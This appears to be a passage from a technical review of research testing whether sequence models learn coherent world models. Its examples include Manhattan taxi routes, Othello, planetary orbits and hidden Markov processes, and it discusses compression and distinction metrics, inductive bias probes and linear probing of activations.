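### Three networks in Manhattan

The map in the experiment has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each street labeled with one of eight compass directions. Vafa and colleagues took the endpoints of real taxi rides from early 2014 and built three training sets. The first contains the shortest path for each ride, which gives 2.9 million sequences. The second contains 31 million noisy shortest paths, computed after randomly changing the street lengths to imitate traffic. The third contains 91 million random walks over the same streets. They trained transformers on each set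 and kept the best model for each, which had 89 million parameters for shortest paths and 1.5 billion for the other two.

When the networks were given a starting point and destination that had not been paired in training, between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the shortest-paths network's routes were the shortest possible. The table also includes the accuracy of a probe, a small model that predicts the current intersection from a network's internal activations.

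| Training data | Legal next turn | Location probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The scores of 1.00 for legal turns are rounded up, because no network was perfect. The low scores for shortest paths are reproducible. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a network of similar size on the same data and got 0.108 for compression and 0.357 and 0.210 for distinction.

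The shortest-paths network's poor performance on distinction may come partly from its training data, which contain neither illegal turns nor legal turns that make the trip longer. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) describes the same problem for chess, where a network trained on good games has no way to distinguish illegal moves from bad ones. Even a network with a perfect map would reject most legal detours if it had learned to give only the shortest route, so its distinction recall would be low.

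Compression is a fairer test of such a network. With a perfect map, it would give the same onward route after any two histories that reach the same intersection with the same destination, so its compression score of 0.10 is stronger evidence against a coherent map than its recall score of 0.20. Some doubt remains because Vafa and colleagues generate the histories by walking randomly backwards from an intersection, which produces routes quite unlike those the network trained on.

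A lack of indirect routes in the training data cannot explain the random-walks network's errors, since its data are full of them. Its near-perfect distinction scores show that it distinguishes different places. But for half of the states in the test, it treated two routes to the same place as if they led to different places. This error appears only in longer continuations, since the network scored 1.00 on compression when the test looked only one turn ahead.

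Short training was partly responsible. Vafa and colleagues trained on the random walks for one pass, and Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) report in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that performance has not converged by then. After six passes, their ordinary transformer scored 0.65. They also trained a network to predict its own next internal state from its current one and the next token, which favors a compact summary of the history, and it scored 0.71. Both networks had perfect scores for legal next turns.

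A related change helped much less with shortest paths. Zhong and colleagues trained networks to predict up to eight tokens ahead and tied the predictions to the network's later internal states. The similarity of internal states for two routes to the same place rose from 0.69 to 0.85, but compression rose only from 0.108 to 0.143, and distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285. Internal states can evidently become much more alike without the model accepting the same routes from them.

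### Drawing the map that the routes imply

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Their algorithm starts with the real intersections and no streets. It reads 6,400 routes one by one and adds a real street whenever that accounts for the next turn. If no real street matches a turn, the algorithm adds a false one, choosing the endpoint that lets it follow the rest of the route for as long as possible. It limits the length of streets and the number that can leave each intersection.

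The resulting maps look little like Manhattan. Even the map from the random-walks network has streets that pass over other streets, and some that leave an intersection towards the northwest but end to the east of it. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a few random errors could produce such a map by mislabelling a turn in a fifth of a set of correct routes, to match the network's share of invalid routes. The map from these corrupted routes was much closer to the real one.

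This comparison is good evidence that the errors are not isolated slips, but it matches only the number of bad routes, and a bad route from the network may contain more than one wrong turn. The picture deserves more caution because a network that gives directions need not contain a fixed map, so the drawing depends partly on the algorithm's rules. With the main settings, the algorithm failed to fit 1,987 of the random-walks network's routes, far more than the fifth that were invalid. Some valid routes must therefore have failed because the algorithm had already drawn false streets.

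### What happens after a detour

An incoherent street map might not matter if the network's routes still reach their destinations. To find out when it does matter, Vafa and colleagues made the networks take detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that kept the destination within reach, then let the network continue from there. The table gives the share of valid routes.

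| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The drop at a 1% detour rate is worse than it looks, because most of the routes had no detours. The shortest-path sequences average about 38 turns, so roughly two routes in three have no detour at all. About the same share of routes were valid, which suggests that the shortest-paths network rarely recovered from even one unexpected turn, something a human driver with a map would do easily.

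The detour results agree only partly with the metrics of Vafa and colleagues, who take the agreement as a sign that the metrics work. The network trained on random walks failed the compression test for half of the states, yet 97% of its routes were valid when half of its turns could be replaced. Its resistance to detours fits its distinction scores much better than its compression score. It also fits its training data, which contained many wandering routes.

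Teoh and colleagues' results are further evidence that compression is only loosely linked to route validity. One of their networks, trained to predict several future tokens jointly, scored 0.32 on compression, about half the ordinary transformer's 0.65. With a 75% chance of a detour at each turn, 87% of its routes were valid, compared with 85% for the ordinary transformer. Another network scored 0.64 on compression, and 95% of its routes were valid. A low compression score is therefore evidence that a network treats equivalent histories differently, but it is a poor predictor of how often the network will produce invalid routes.

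### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on two existing networks that predict moves in Othello, a board game in which different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, 0.65 on distinction precision and 0.27 on recall. The one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the networks' choices, 5% of the championship network's games remained valid, compared with 97% of the synthetic network's.

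The synthetic-games network shows that a transformer can come close to passing, even though a single disagreement in 30 sampled continuations fails a pair. The championship network may do poorly for the same reason as the shortest-paths network, since strong players seldom make bad moves even when those moves are legal. The results for these last two networks suggest that records of skilled behaviour are a poor source of information about what the rules allow.

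Vafa and colleagues tested large language models with a puzzle about three people in three seats. The models read statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1", and the state is the set of seating arrangements that remain possible. A further statement is legal if it is consistent with at least one of those arrangements. Because the researchers had no access to token probabilities, they asked each model whether a further statement was possible and let it reason in words before answering. To test compression, they gave the model two different sets of statements that left the same arrangements open and compared its answers about five further statements.

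GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed the whole arrangement, but it scored 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. The highest compression score in the results table is 0.53, for the 110-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 40%. The lowest is 0.08, for Llama 2. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

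The scores also make the models' answers look worse than they are, because a model fails a pair if it contradicts itself about any one of the five statements. A model that judged each statement correctly 84% of the time, with independent errors, would give matching answers about any given statement 73% of the time and about all five only 21% of the time, which is GPT-4's score. The test shows that the models were inconsistent, but it cannot distinguish a model with a distorted idea of the puzzle from one that has the right idea and often makes mistakes in reasoning.

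### How much depends on the threshold

The results for Manhattan depend on the 0.01 threshold. If the threshold were zero, a network that gives every token some probability would accept everything, like the uniform guesser, so it would have perfect compression but no ability to distinguish states. A high threshold turns small differences in probability into disagreements. At 0.01, for example, a turn counts as legal after a history that gives it a probability of 0.011 but illegal after one that gives it 0.009.

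Vafa and colleagues repeated the tests with other thresholds, using smaller samples. For the random-walks network, the scores were as follows.

| Threshold | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

They conclude that no threshold makes any of the networks coherent. That is correct if coherence means perfect scores, but the size of the failure varies widely. At a threshold of 0.0001, the random-walks network has compression of 0.79 and almost perfect distinction, so its failure is much milder than the headline compression figure of 0.50 suggests. The shortest-paths network's failure depends less on the threshold. Its compression rises to 0.70 at the lowest threshold, but its distinction recall never exceeds 0.29.

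Balogh and Jelasity call the threshold ad hoc and propose a test without one. They call a model sound if the move it chooses is legal after every valid sequence. A single valid sequence that leads to an illegal choice disproves soundness, and they use an adversary to search for one. In chess, the adversary plays white and always moves legally, and the network replies as black. The strongest adversary picks the move that makes the network give the highest probability to an illegal reply.

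They trained 24 chess networks and played each adversary against each network in 1,000 games, starting from different openings. On ordinary test games, the networks with the largest training sets chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time, but none was sound. Against a network trained on ten million random games, the strongest adversary forced an illegal move in 97% of games. An adversary that played the legal move to which the network gave the lowest probability, as in a harsher version of the Manhattan detours, succeeded in 52%, less often than one that moved at random. The Manhattan detour scores may therefore understate how easily a stronger adversary could make the route models fail.

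Networks trained on human games seemed more robust at first. The strongest adversary beat one of them in a little over 38% of games when the openings came from its training data, but in 86% after 60 random legal moves. The shortest-paths network in Manhattan was similarly reliable until something pushed it off the shortest path.

Soundness is narrower than recovery. A network could be sound if it had one safe reply for every position and no information about the other legal moves. The adversarial test also avoids the threshold only because it doesn't check whether the network treats two routes to the same position alike.

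### Worlds without a known automaton

Both methods need a tester who can say which moves are legal, although Balogh and Jelasity's test works for rules that no finite automaton can express. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the main limitation of their work is its restriction to finite automata. They expect the ideas of compression and distinction to carry over to more complicated or unknown worlds, but leave that for later research.

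Researchers still use the next-token test even when the automaton is known. *ZeroS* (2026) evaluates a more efficient kind of transformer on *RegBench*, a benchmark that generates random automata with 4 to 12 states. A model reads 10 to 20 example strings from one automaton and has to continue in the same language. The score is the share of its top predictions that are legal, which *ZeroS* treats as a direct measure of how well the model has learned the language's structure. Cumulative Connect-4 shows why a model can score well without learning that structure, although the test is more demanding when different states allow different symbols.

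The test has to change for random worlds. In the building with two corridors, the door may be on either side whether the lamp was blue or yellow, so both colours allow the same continuations. A test based on legal continuations would count them as one state and give a perfect compression score to a model that kept no record of the lamp's colour.

The natural fix is to compare probabilities, so that two histories are equivalent if every possible future has the same probability after either one. A tester would still need a threshold for how large a difference in probability counts as a disagreement.

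Compression would be the easier half to test in an unfamiliar world, because the tester needs only pairs of histories known to be equivalent. For example, the robot might pass a blue lamp on two walks and pause briefly on one of them. Its forecasts for the door should be the same on both walks, and a tester can check this without knowing how reliable the lamp is. A model that always forecast 0.5 would also pass, and to catch it the tester would need some knowledge of which histories lead to different futures.

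## An orbit model asked to recover the force of gravity

The Manhattan tests check whether a finished model's answers are consistent with each other. A tester can also teach the model something new about the same world and see how it generalises. For example, a driver with a good map who learns that one corner has a toll will expect the toll whichever way they get there. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) built a test on this idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* and applied it to a network that predicts planetary orbits. Three of the four authors had also worked on the Manhattan study.

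The researchers chose orbits because of a famous step in the history of physics. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits well enough to predict their positions, and Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force that also accounts for tides and the flight of cannonballs. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says both men's models worked about equally well on the original task, but Newton's ideas generalised to new tasks.

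### Learning from many small datasets

A learner's inductive bias is the set of functions it tends to use when it extrapolates from a few examples. A world model allows only functions that depend on the state alone. Vafa and colleagues write φ(x) for the state that a history x leads to, and call a dataset consistent with the world model if every label is a function of φ(x).

The inductive bias probe starts with a trained network and a proposed world model. The tester makes up a small dataset consistent with the world model, for example by giving each state a random label. The tester then fine-tunes a copy of the network (trains it further) on this dataset and records its predictions for other histories. After repeating this with many datasets, the tester checks which histories get similar predictions from the same copy. No single extrapolation counts as correct, because the world model allows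 many. Unlike an ordinary probe, the test doesn't use the network's internal activations.

With a finite number of states and yes-or-no labels, there are two scores. If m_D(x) is the prediction for history x after fine-tuning on dataset D, they are

R-IB = Pr[m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)],

D-IB = 1 − Pr[m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)],

where the probabilities are taken over datasets and pairs of histories. R-IB is high if histories that lead to the same state get the same prediction, and D-IB is high if histories that lead to different states often get different ones. The scores resemble compression and distinction, but they measure how the network learns instead of what it already accepts.

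Suppose a walker starts at the left end of a row of five positions. "Right, right" and "right, stay, right" both lead to the third position. If 80 of 100 fine-tuned copies give these two histories the same label, the pair contributes 0.8 to R-IB. A network that always predicted the same label would have a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero. A perfect learner has a raw D-IB of 0.5, because the random labels of two different states match half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that a perfect score is 1.

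Planets have continuous states, so exact agreement is too strict. The general version measures how well the prediction for one history can be worked out from the prediction for another:

Î(x, x′) = −min_h E_D[ℓ(h(m_D(x)), m_D(x′))],

where ℓ is a penalty for error and h is a function from a permitted set. In the orbit experiment, h leaves the prediction unchanged and ℓ is squared error, so Î is minus the average squared difference between the two predictions. The tester computes the same quantity, I*, for an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state as its input. The network's inductive bias towards the world model is then

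IB(a, b) = E[Î(x, x′) | a ≤ I*(x, x′) ≤ b].

This is the network's average score on pairs for which the oracle's score is between a and b. If the network extrapolates like the oracle, a plot of its average score against the oracle's score follows the 45-degree line.

### Twenty billion tokens of orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets. Each star had between 0.5 and 5 times the sun's mass, and each planet had between a ten-millionth and a thousandth of the sun's mass. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other. Each sequence began with a marker showing whether the interval was a week or six months, then recorded the positions of the star and planets at that interval. Vafa and colleagues turned positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The sequences contained 20 billion tokens in total.

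The model was a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained to predict the next token. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means that they account for all the variation in the true positions. Compared with a forecast that repeated the last position, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times lower one step ahead and about 1,000 times lower 100 steps ahead.

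The network never received masses, velocities or forces. It could compute a velocity from two successive positions, and the star's mass from the size and period of an orbit. But a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, because the pull on the planet and its resistance to acceleration both grow in proportion to its mass. No model could recover the planet's mass from these sequences, and the possible values span a factor of 10,000.

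For the inductive bias probe, Vafa and colleagues described each state by six numbers giving the relative position, relative velocity and two masses. They made 100 datasets of 100 examples, each labelled with a different linear function of the state, and fine-tuned a copy of the network on each dataset. The results were far from the 45-degree line. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states. Some of this failure may be unavoidable, because the oracle received the planet's mass and the network could not infer it.

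### The forces it predicted

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, given the true force at 1% of the points on each orbit. They scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit had length 1. Most of these orbits are nearly circular, so the correct answer is mainly an arrow of about that length pointing at the sun. The network predicted these arrows poorly, and a hidden mass cannot explain the errors because the scaling removes the masses of the planet and the sun from the problem.

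A larger test used the unscaled size of the force in 10,000 systems with one planet each. The fine-tuning data included two labelled points from every test system, so the network had some information about each planet's mass. Vafa and colleagues then used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fits the network's predictions. The formula could use the true distance r, planet mass m₁ and star mass m₂. They ran the search on five samples, which they call galaxies.

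| Source | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

The search found Newton's law in all five samples when it used predictions from an oracle that received the true state. The oracle predicted each force by averaging the forces in the two most similar training states, and the test points were chosen to resemble the training states. The result therefore shows that the search can find the law from good predictions, but not that anyone could make such predictions from positions alone.

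A variant of the experiment addresses that objection. Vafa and colleagues trained another network on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, so that both masses affected the motion. The resulting formula, m₁/exp(r), was still wrong.

The evidence does not support the paper's conclusion that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each galaxy. The five galaxies are random samples of points from the same test set, and all the predictions come from one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. When no short formula fits that function well, the search can easily return a different bad formula each time. The second formula is practically constant, since a planet's mass is at most 0.001 in these units. The network's predictions clearly do not follow Newton's law, but the table gives little evidence of what they follow instead.

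### Rows of positions and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues also tested a transformer, two older recurrent designs (RNN and LSTM) and two newer ones (Mamba and Mamba-2) on simpler worlds. In one of these, the row of positions, the networks scored well with two or three positions but worse with more. With five, every network's top prediction was always a legal move, but the transformer had an R-IB of 0.48 and a D-IB of 0.68. The LSTM did best, with 0.78 and 0.92.

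In Othello, the top predicted move was legal more than 99% of the time. The table compares networks trained on Othello games with networks that started the new tasks from random weights. The last column gives their accuracy on a practical task, deciding which color has more disks on the board.

| Network | Starting point | R-IB | D-IB | Majority task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | Random weights | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
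| RNN | Othello training | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| LSTM | Random weights | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| LSTM | Othello training | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Transformer | Random weights | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Transformer | Othello training | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Mamba | Random weights | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Mamba | Othello training | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Mamba-2 | Random weights | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
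| Mamba-2 | Othello training | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.97 |

Training on Othello lowered D-IB for every network, so the trained networks confused different boards more often. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by which moves are legal, since their original task required only that. To test this, they computed D-IB separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves, where the transformer scored 0.46, and pairs with different legal moves, where it scored 0.63. All five networks showed a gap in the same direction, in Othello and on the row of positions. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the whole board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

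This is reasonable evidence for the grouping, but the comparison of pairs has a confound. In a row of five, the three middle positions allow the same moves, so two positions with the same moves are at most two steps apart, while two with different moves can be four steps apart. A network that confused nearby positions would show a similar gap. The Othello comparison may have the same problem, because it does not match pairs of boards for overall similarity. The reconstructed boards are more convincing because they show the kind of mistake the hypothesis predicts.

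The majority task raises a bigger problem for the inductive bias probe. Othello training increased the transformer's accuracy on this task from 0.75 to 0.96, though its R-IB barely changed and its D-IB fell. Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better scores transfer better, and report correlations of up to 0.97 between transfer performance and the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB). But they report these correlations without their signs. When calculated from their published scores, the correlation between the ratio and accuracy is about −0.48 for the majority task and −0.65 and −0.96 for two similar tasks, so networks with a higher ratio tended to transfer worse. Excluding the RNN with random weights weakens the −0.96 correlation to about −0.43.

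A likely reason is that random labels are unusual to learn. Information about the number of black disks helps with the majority task but not with a label assigned to each board by coin toss. The probe therefore measures whether a network treats the state as an indivisible unit, and a network can have plenty of useful information about the board without doing that.

### Missing knowledge or an unsuitable test

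A network that fails after fine-tuning may lack the knowledge, or it may have knowledge that fine-tuning does not bring out. Longer fine-tuning does not seem to help. In Othello, the transformer's scores were nearly the same after 500 steps as after 100. Increasing the number of examples from 100 to 500 did change the scores, but it raised D-IB from 0.62 to 0.85 and lowered R-IB from 0.70 to 0.58.

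Vafa and colleagues also gave a version of the force task to the large language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from an orbit, with ten values of the force, and had to predict the remaining values. The prompt did not mention that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although the models had trained on large amounts of text about physics. The result is weak evidence about current models, since these date from 2025, but it shows how a system can fail such a test despite having learned the relevant law.

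Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning destroyed knowledge that the orbit network had. They repeated the experiment, and also fitted a linear formula to estimate the force from the activations of a trained network that they left unchanged. On new systems, the formula's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. A linear formula fitted to the raw inputs reached only 0.45, so the network had done part of the computation. After full fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions had a correlation of 0.05 with the true force. For Jupiter, the correlation was about −0.9, as if the sun repelled the planet.

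The comparison favours the linear formula in some ways. Internò and colleagues fitted it to 10,000 labelled trajectories like those in the original training data, whereas their fine-tuning data had only one star mass. This matches the solar-system test but not the larger one, which used many different stars. Internò and colleagues also list a learning rate of 0.001 for fine-tuning, five times the rate that worked best for Vafa and colleagues, and a high rate could itself damage the network. The best formula that symbolic regression found for their readout was 0.1/r² plus a sine term. The inverse-square part includes neither mass, though in Newton's law the force is proportional to both. The replication is good evidence that the network contains more information about force than fine-tuning revealed, but not that it contains Newton's law.

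Another explanation is that the network lacks a good map of the 7,000 bins. When training starts, it has no information about which bins are next to each other. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the network that Vafa and colleagues released. They used a linear formula to estimate each bin's coordinate from the numbers the network uses to represent it. The R² was only about 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. They argue that without a good map, a network cannot work out distances, and so cannot work out forces. But a network that predicts positions so accurately must have finer information in some form, and they acknowledge that a linear formula might miss it.

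Liu and colleagues then trained networks on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs to keep errors from building up. They could read the force almost perfectly (R² about 0.999) from a network that used two past positions, but the measurements of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). With 100 positions, R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. The network with the longer history also made better forecasts, so choosing the model with the lowest prediction error here would mean choosing the one closer to Kepler's description of orbits than to Newton's.

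Their task was easier, though, because every star had the same mass, and the force per unit of planet mass therefore depended only on position. The result shows that a transformer can represent this force when its design favors doing so, but not that it can infer an unseen mass and use it.

Reading a quantity from a network also doesn't show that the network uses it. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network to predict a pendulum's next state and could read the pendulum's energy from it perfectly. When they replaced the energy value inside the network with one from another state, the prediction hardly changed. The orbit network might likewise contain information about force that it doesn't use in its forecasts.

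The orbit experiment supports the claim that, after this kind of fine-tuning, the network did not answer new questions about force as someone using Newton's law would. This is a result about transfer, and it does not establish that the network lacked information about the force. That distinction matters less to someone who plans to fine-tune the network, because they would gain little from knowledge that fine-tuning cannot use.

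Models with more readable states do sometimes transfer better. Gupta and Leslie (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained transformers on Rubik's Cubes and then improved them with reinforcement learning. For a fixed amount of fine-tuning, how accurately a probe could read the cube's state strongly predicted how much the networks improved.

### A computer made of dominoes

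Even if a network passed all these tests, it might not have human-level understanding. Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that such understanding takes more than a correct world model, by which they mean an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They do not claim that AI systems cannot understand.

One of their cases comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. The chains split, join and loop to test whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone places 641 dominoes in the input chain and tips the first. One chain falls if the machine finds a divisor, and a different chain falls if it finds none.

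An observer asks why a domino in the divisor chain never falls. A model that tracks every domino can show that its neighbours never fell, and that theirs didn't either, all the way back to the start. Gupta and Pruthi accept that this is accurate, but say it misses the explanation, which is that 641 is prime. They argue that no amount of tracking dominoes would reveal this.

Gupta and Pruthi object to the obvious reply of including "641 is prime" among the states of the world model. They argue that if states can include any abstraction, defenders of the theory can explain away any failure by adding another state, so nothing could refute the theory. They also call the reply circular, because it puts the understanding into the states.

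The worry about refutation is weaker if the tester has to name the states in advance, as the inductive bias probe requires. A tester could propose that a model groups numbers by whether they are prime, fine-tune it on a few labels that depend on this, and see whether it labels new numbers correctly. The model could fail this test, but passing would show only that it uses the distinction between prime and composite numbers. Gupta and Pruthi ask whether it understands why that distinction explains the dominoes.

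## Finding the hidden state inside a trained network

A network can fail on new questions for reasons other than missing information, as the dispute over the orbit network showed. A more direct method is to examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes while producing a forecast. In a simulated world, the tester knows the hidden state behind every history and can check whether the activations contain it.

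### What a probe can learn by itself

To train a probe, a tester runs the network on many inputs, records the activations at one layer and labels each record with the true value of the quantity the probe should predict. For the probe of the Manhattan networks, that quantity was the taxi's location. The tester then trains the probe to predict the labels from the activations, without changing the network, and measures the probe's accuracy on new records. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the activations, and a nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network.

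High accuracy may come from computation done by the probe rather than the network. Suppose the robot's network in the building with two corridors only stored a copy of every picture so far, including the lamp. A powerful probe could learn to calculate the probability of each corridor from those pictures, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the network had calculated it.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They also made a control task by giving each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe has to memorise them. They call the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task its selectivity.

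| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe identifies parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for the linear probe. But the nonlinear probe can memorise almost any labelling, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

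Other researchers dispute how much random labels reveal. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make the task unnatural, because the control gives "love" only one label even though the word can be a noun or a verb in English. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on the control comes from the probe alone. A different control applies the same kind of probe to a network with random weights, which indicates how much the probe can recover when the network has not been trained.

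### A board inside a network that sees only moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used that second control on a transformer that predicts moves in Othello. Its input is a list of the squares where the players put their discs, and never includes the board, the disc colours or the rules. Each move flips the opposing discs trapped in a line between the new disc and another of the same colour, so a disc can change colour many times, but the moves still determine the board exactly.

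After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. Always predicting "empty" would give an error rate of about 47%. The table gives the lowest error at any layer.

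| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

On the untrained network, the nonlinear probe does little better than the linear one, so the probe alone probably doesn't explain its success on the trained networks. An error rate of 1.7% per square means about one wrong square on a 64-square board, and 9.4% means about six.

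Li and colleagues concluded that the network encodes the board nonlinearly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that this conclusion depended on how the probe labelled the discs. A linear probe works if it labels them "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move.

Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let p be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m × p = +1. No weighted sum of m and p can separate the black cases from the white ones, even if both numbers are easy to read from the network. A probe can therefore fail because the tester chose the wrong quantity to look for.

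### Turning over an encoded disc

Li and colleagues then changed the encoded board to find out whether the network used it. For example, they might want a white disc on one square to be black. They left the list of moves alone and adjusted the activations x in small steps,

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L is the nonlinear probe's loss measured against the altered board, and α is the step size. Each step makes the probe more confident that the disc is black. The network then finishes its computation and predicts the next move.

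A change at one layer may not last, because later layers also receive information about the original board from earlier moves. In one example, an edit at the fifth layer had disappeared by the sixth. Li and colleagues got the best results by editing every layer from the fourth to the last. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares these activations to scratch paper that several layers write on and read from. That would explain why controlling the board may require editing several layers, even though it can be read from one.

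The researchers took the network's top N predictions, where N was the number of legal moves on the altered board. They counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them, then added the two counts. For example, if an edit replaced one of four legal moves with another, a network that still predicted the original four would make one error of each kind, for a score of 2.

On 1,000 boards that can arise in play, the average error was 0.12, compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59. Any mistake adds at least 2 to a board's error, so the predictions were wrong on at most 6% of the first group and 3% of the second.

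The impossible boards are especially useful evidence because the network cannot have memorised the right moves for them from any game. Unlike the probe's accuracy, the edits support the claim that the predicted moves depend on the encoded board. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that claim but argues that calling the encoded board a world model does not justify saying that the network understands its world.

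The encoding can also serve more than one game. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained small transformers on mixtures of Othello-like games with different rules. A linear probe trained on one game could edit the encoded board in another nearly as well as a probe trained on the second game.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

The sequence of moves in an Othello game fully determines the board. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied processes whose histories usually leave the state uncertain. They chose hidden Markov models small enough that they could compute every belief state exactly.

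Their main example, Mess3, has three hidden states and produces the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits a letter. The most likely letter is A in state 1, B in state 2 and C in state 3. That letter has probability 0.85, and the other two have probability 0.075 each.

An observer who knows these probabilities can update a belief after every letter by Bayes' rule.

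| Letters so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

The three probabilities add up to one, so each belief is a point in a triangle. A corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents complete uncertainty. The point's distance from each side gives the probability of the state at the opposite corner. After A, for example, the point is close to the corner for state 1, and a following B moves it most of the way to the corner for state 2. Each letter squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted copy near one corner. Repeating this for many letters produces a fractal, a pattern that recurs at smaller and smaller scales.

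Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers to predict the next letter. At the last layer it has 64 activations for each position in the sequence. They recorded these activations, a, for all possible inputs, along with the correct belief, b, and used linear regression to find the weights W and constants c that made

b ≈ Wa + c

as accurate as possible. When they plotted the estimated beliefs, the fractal appeared, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the records and tested it on the rest. As a control, they shuffled the beliefs among the records. The regression then put every point near the centre, so it could not have drawn the fractal from arbitrary activations.

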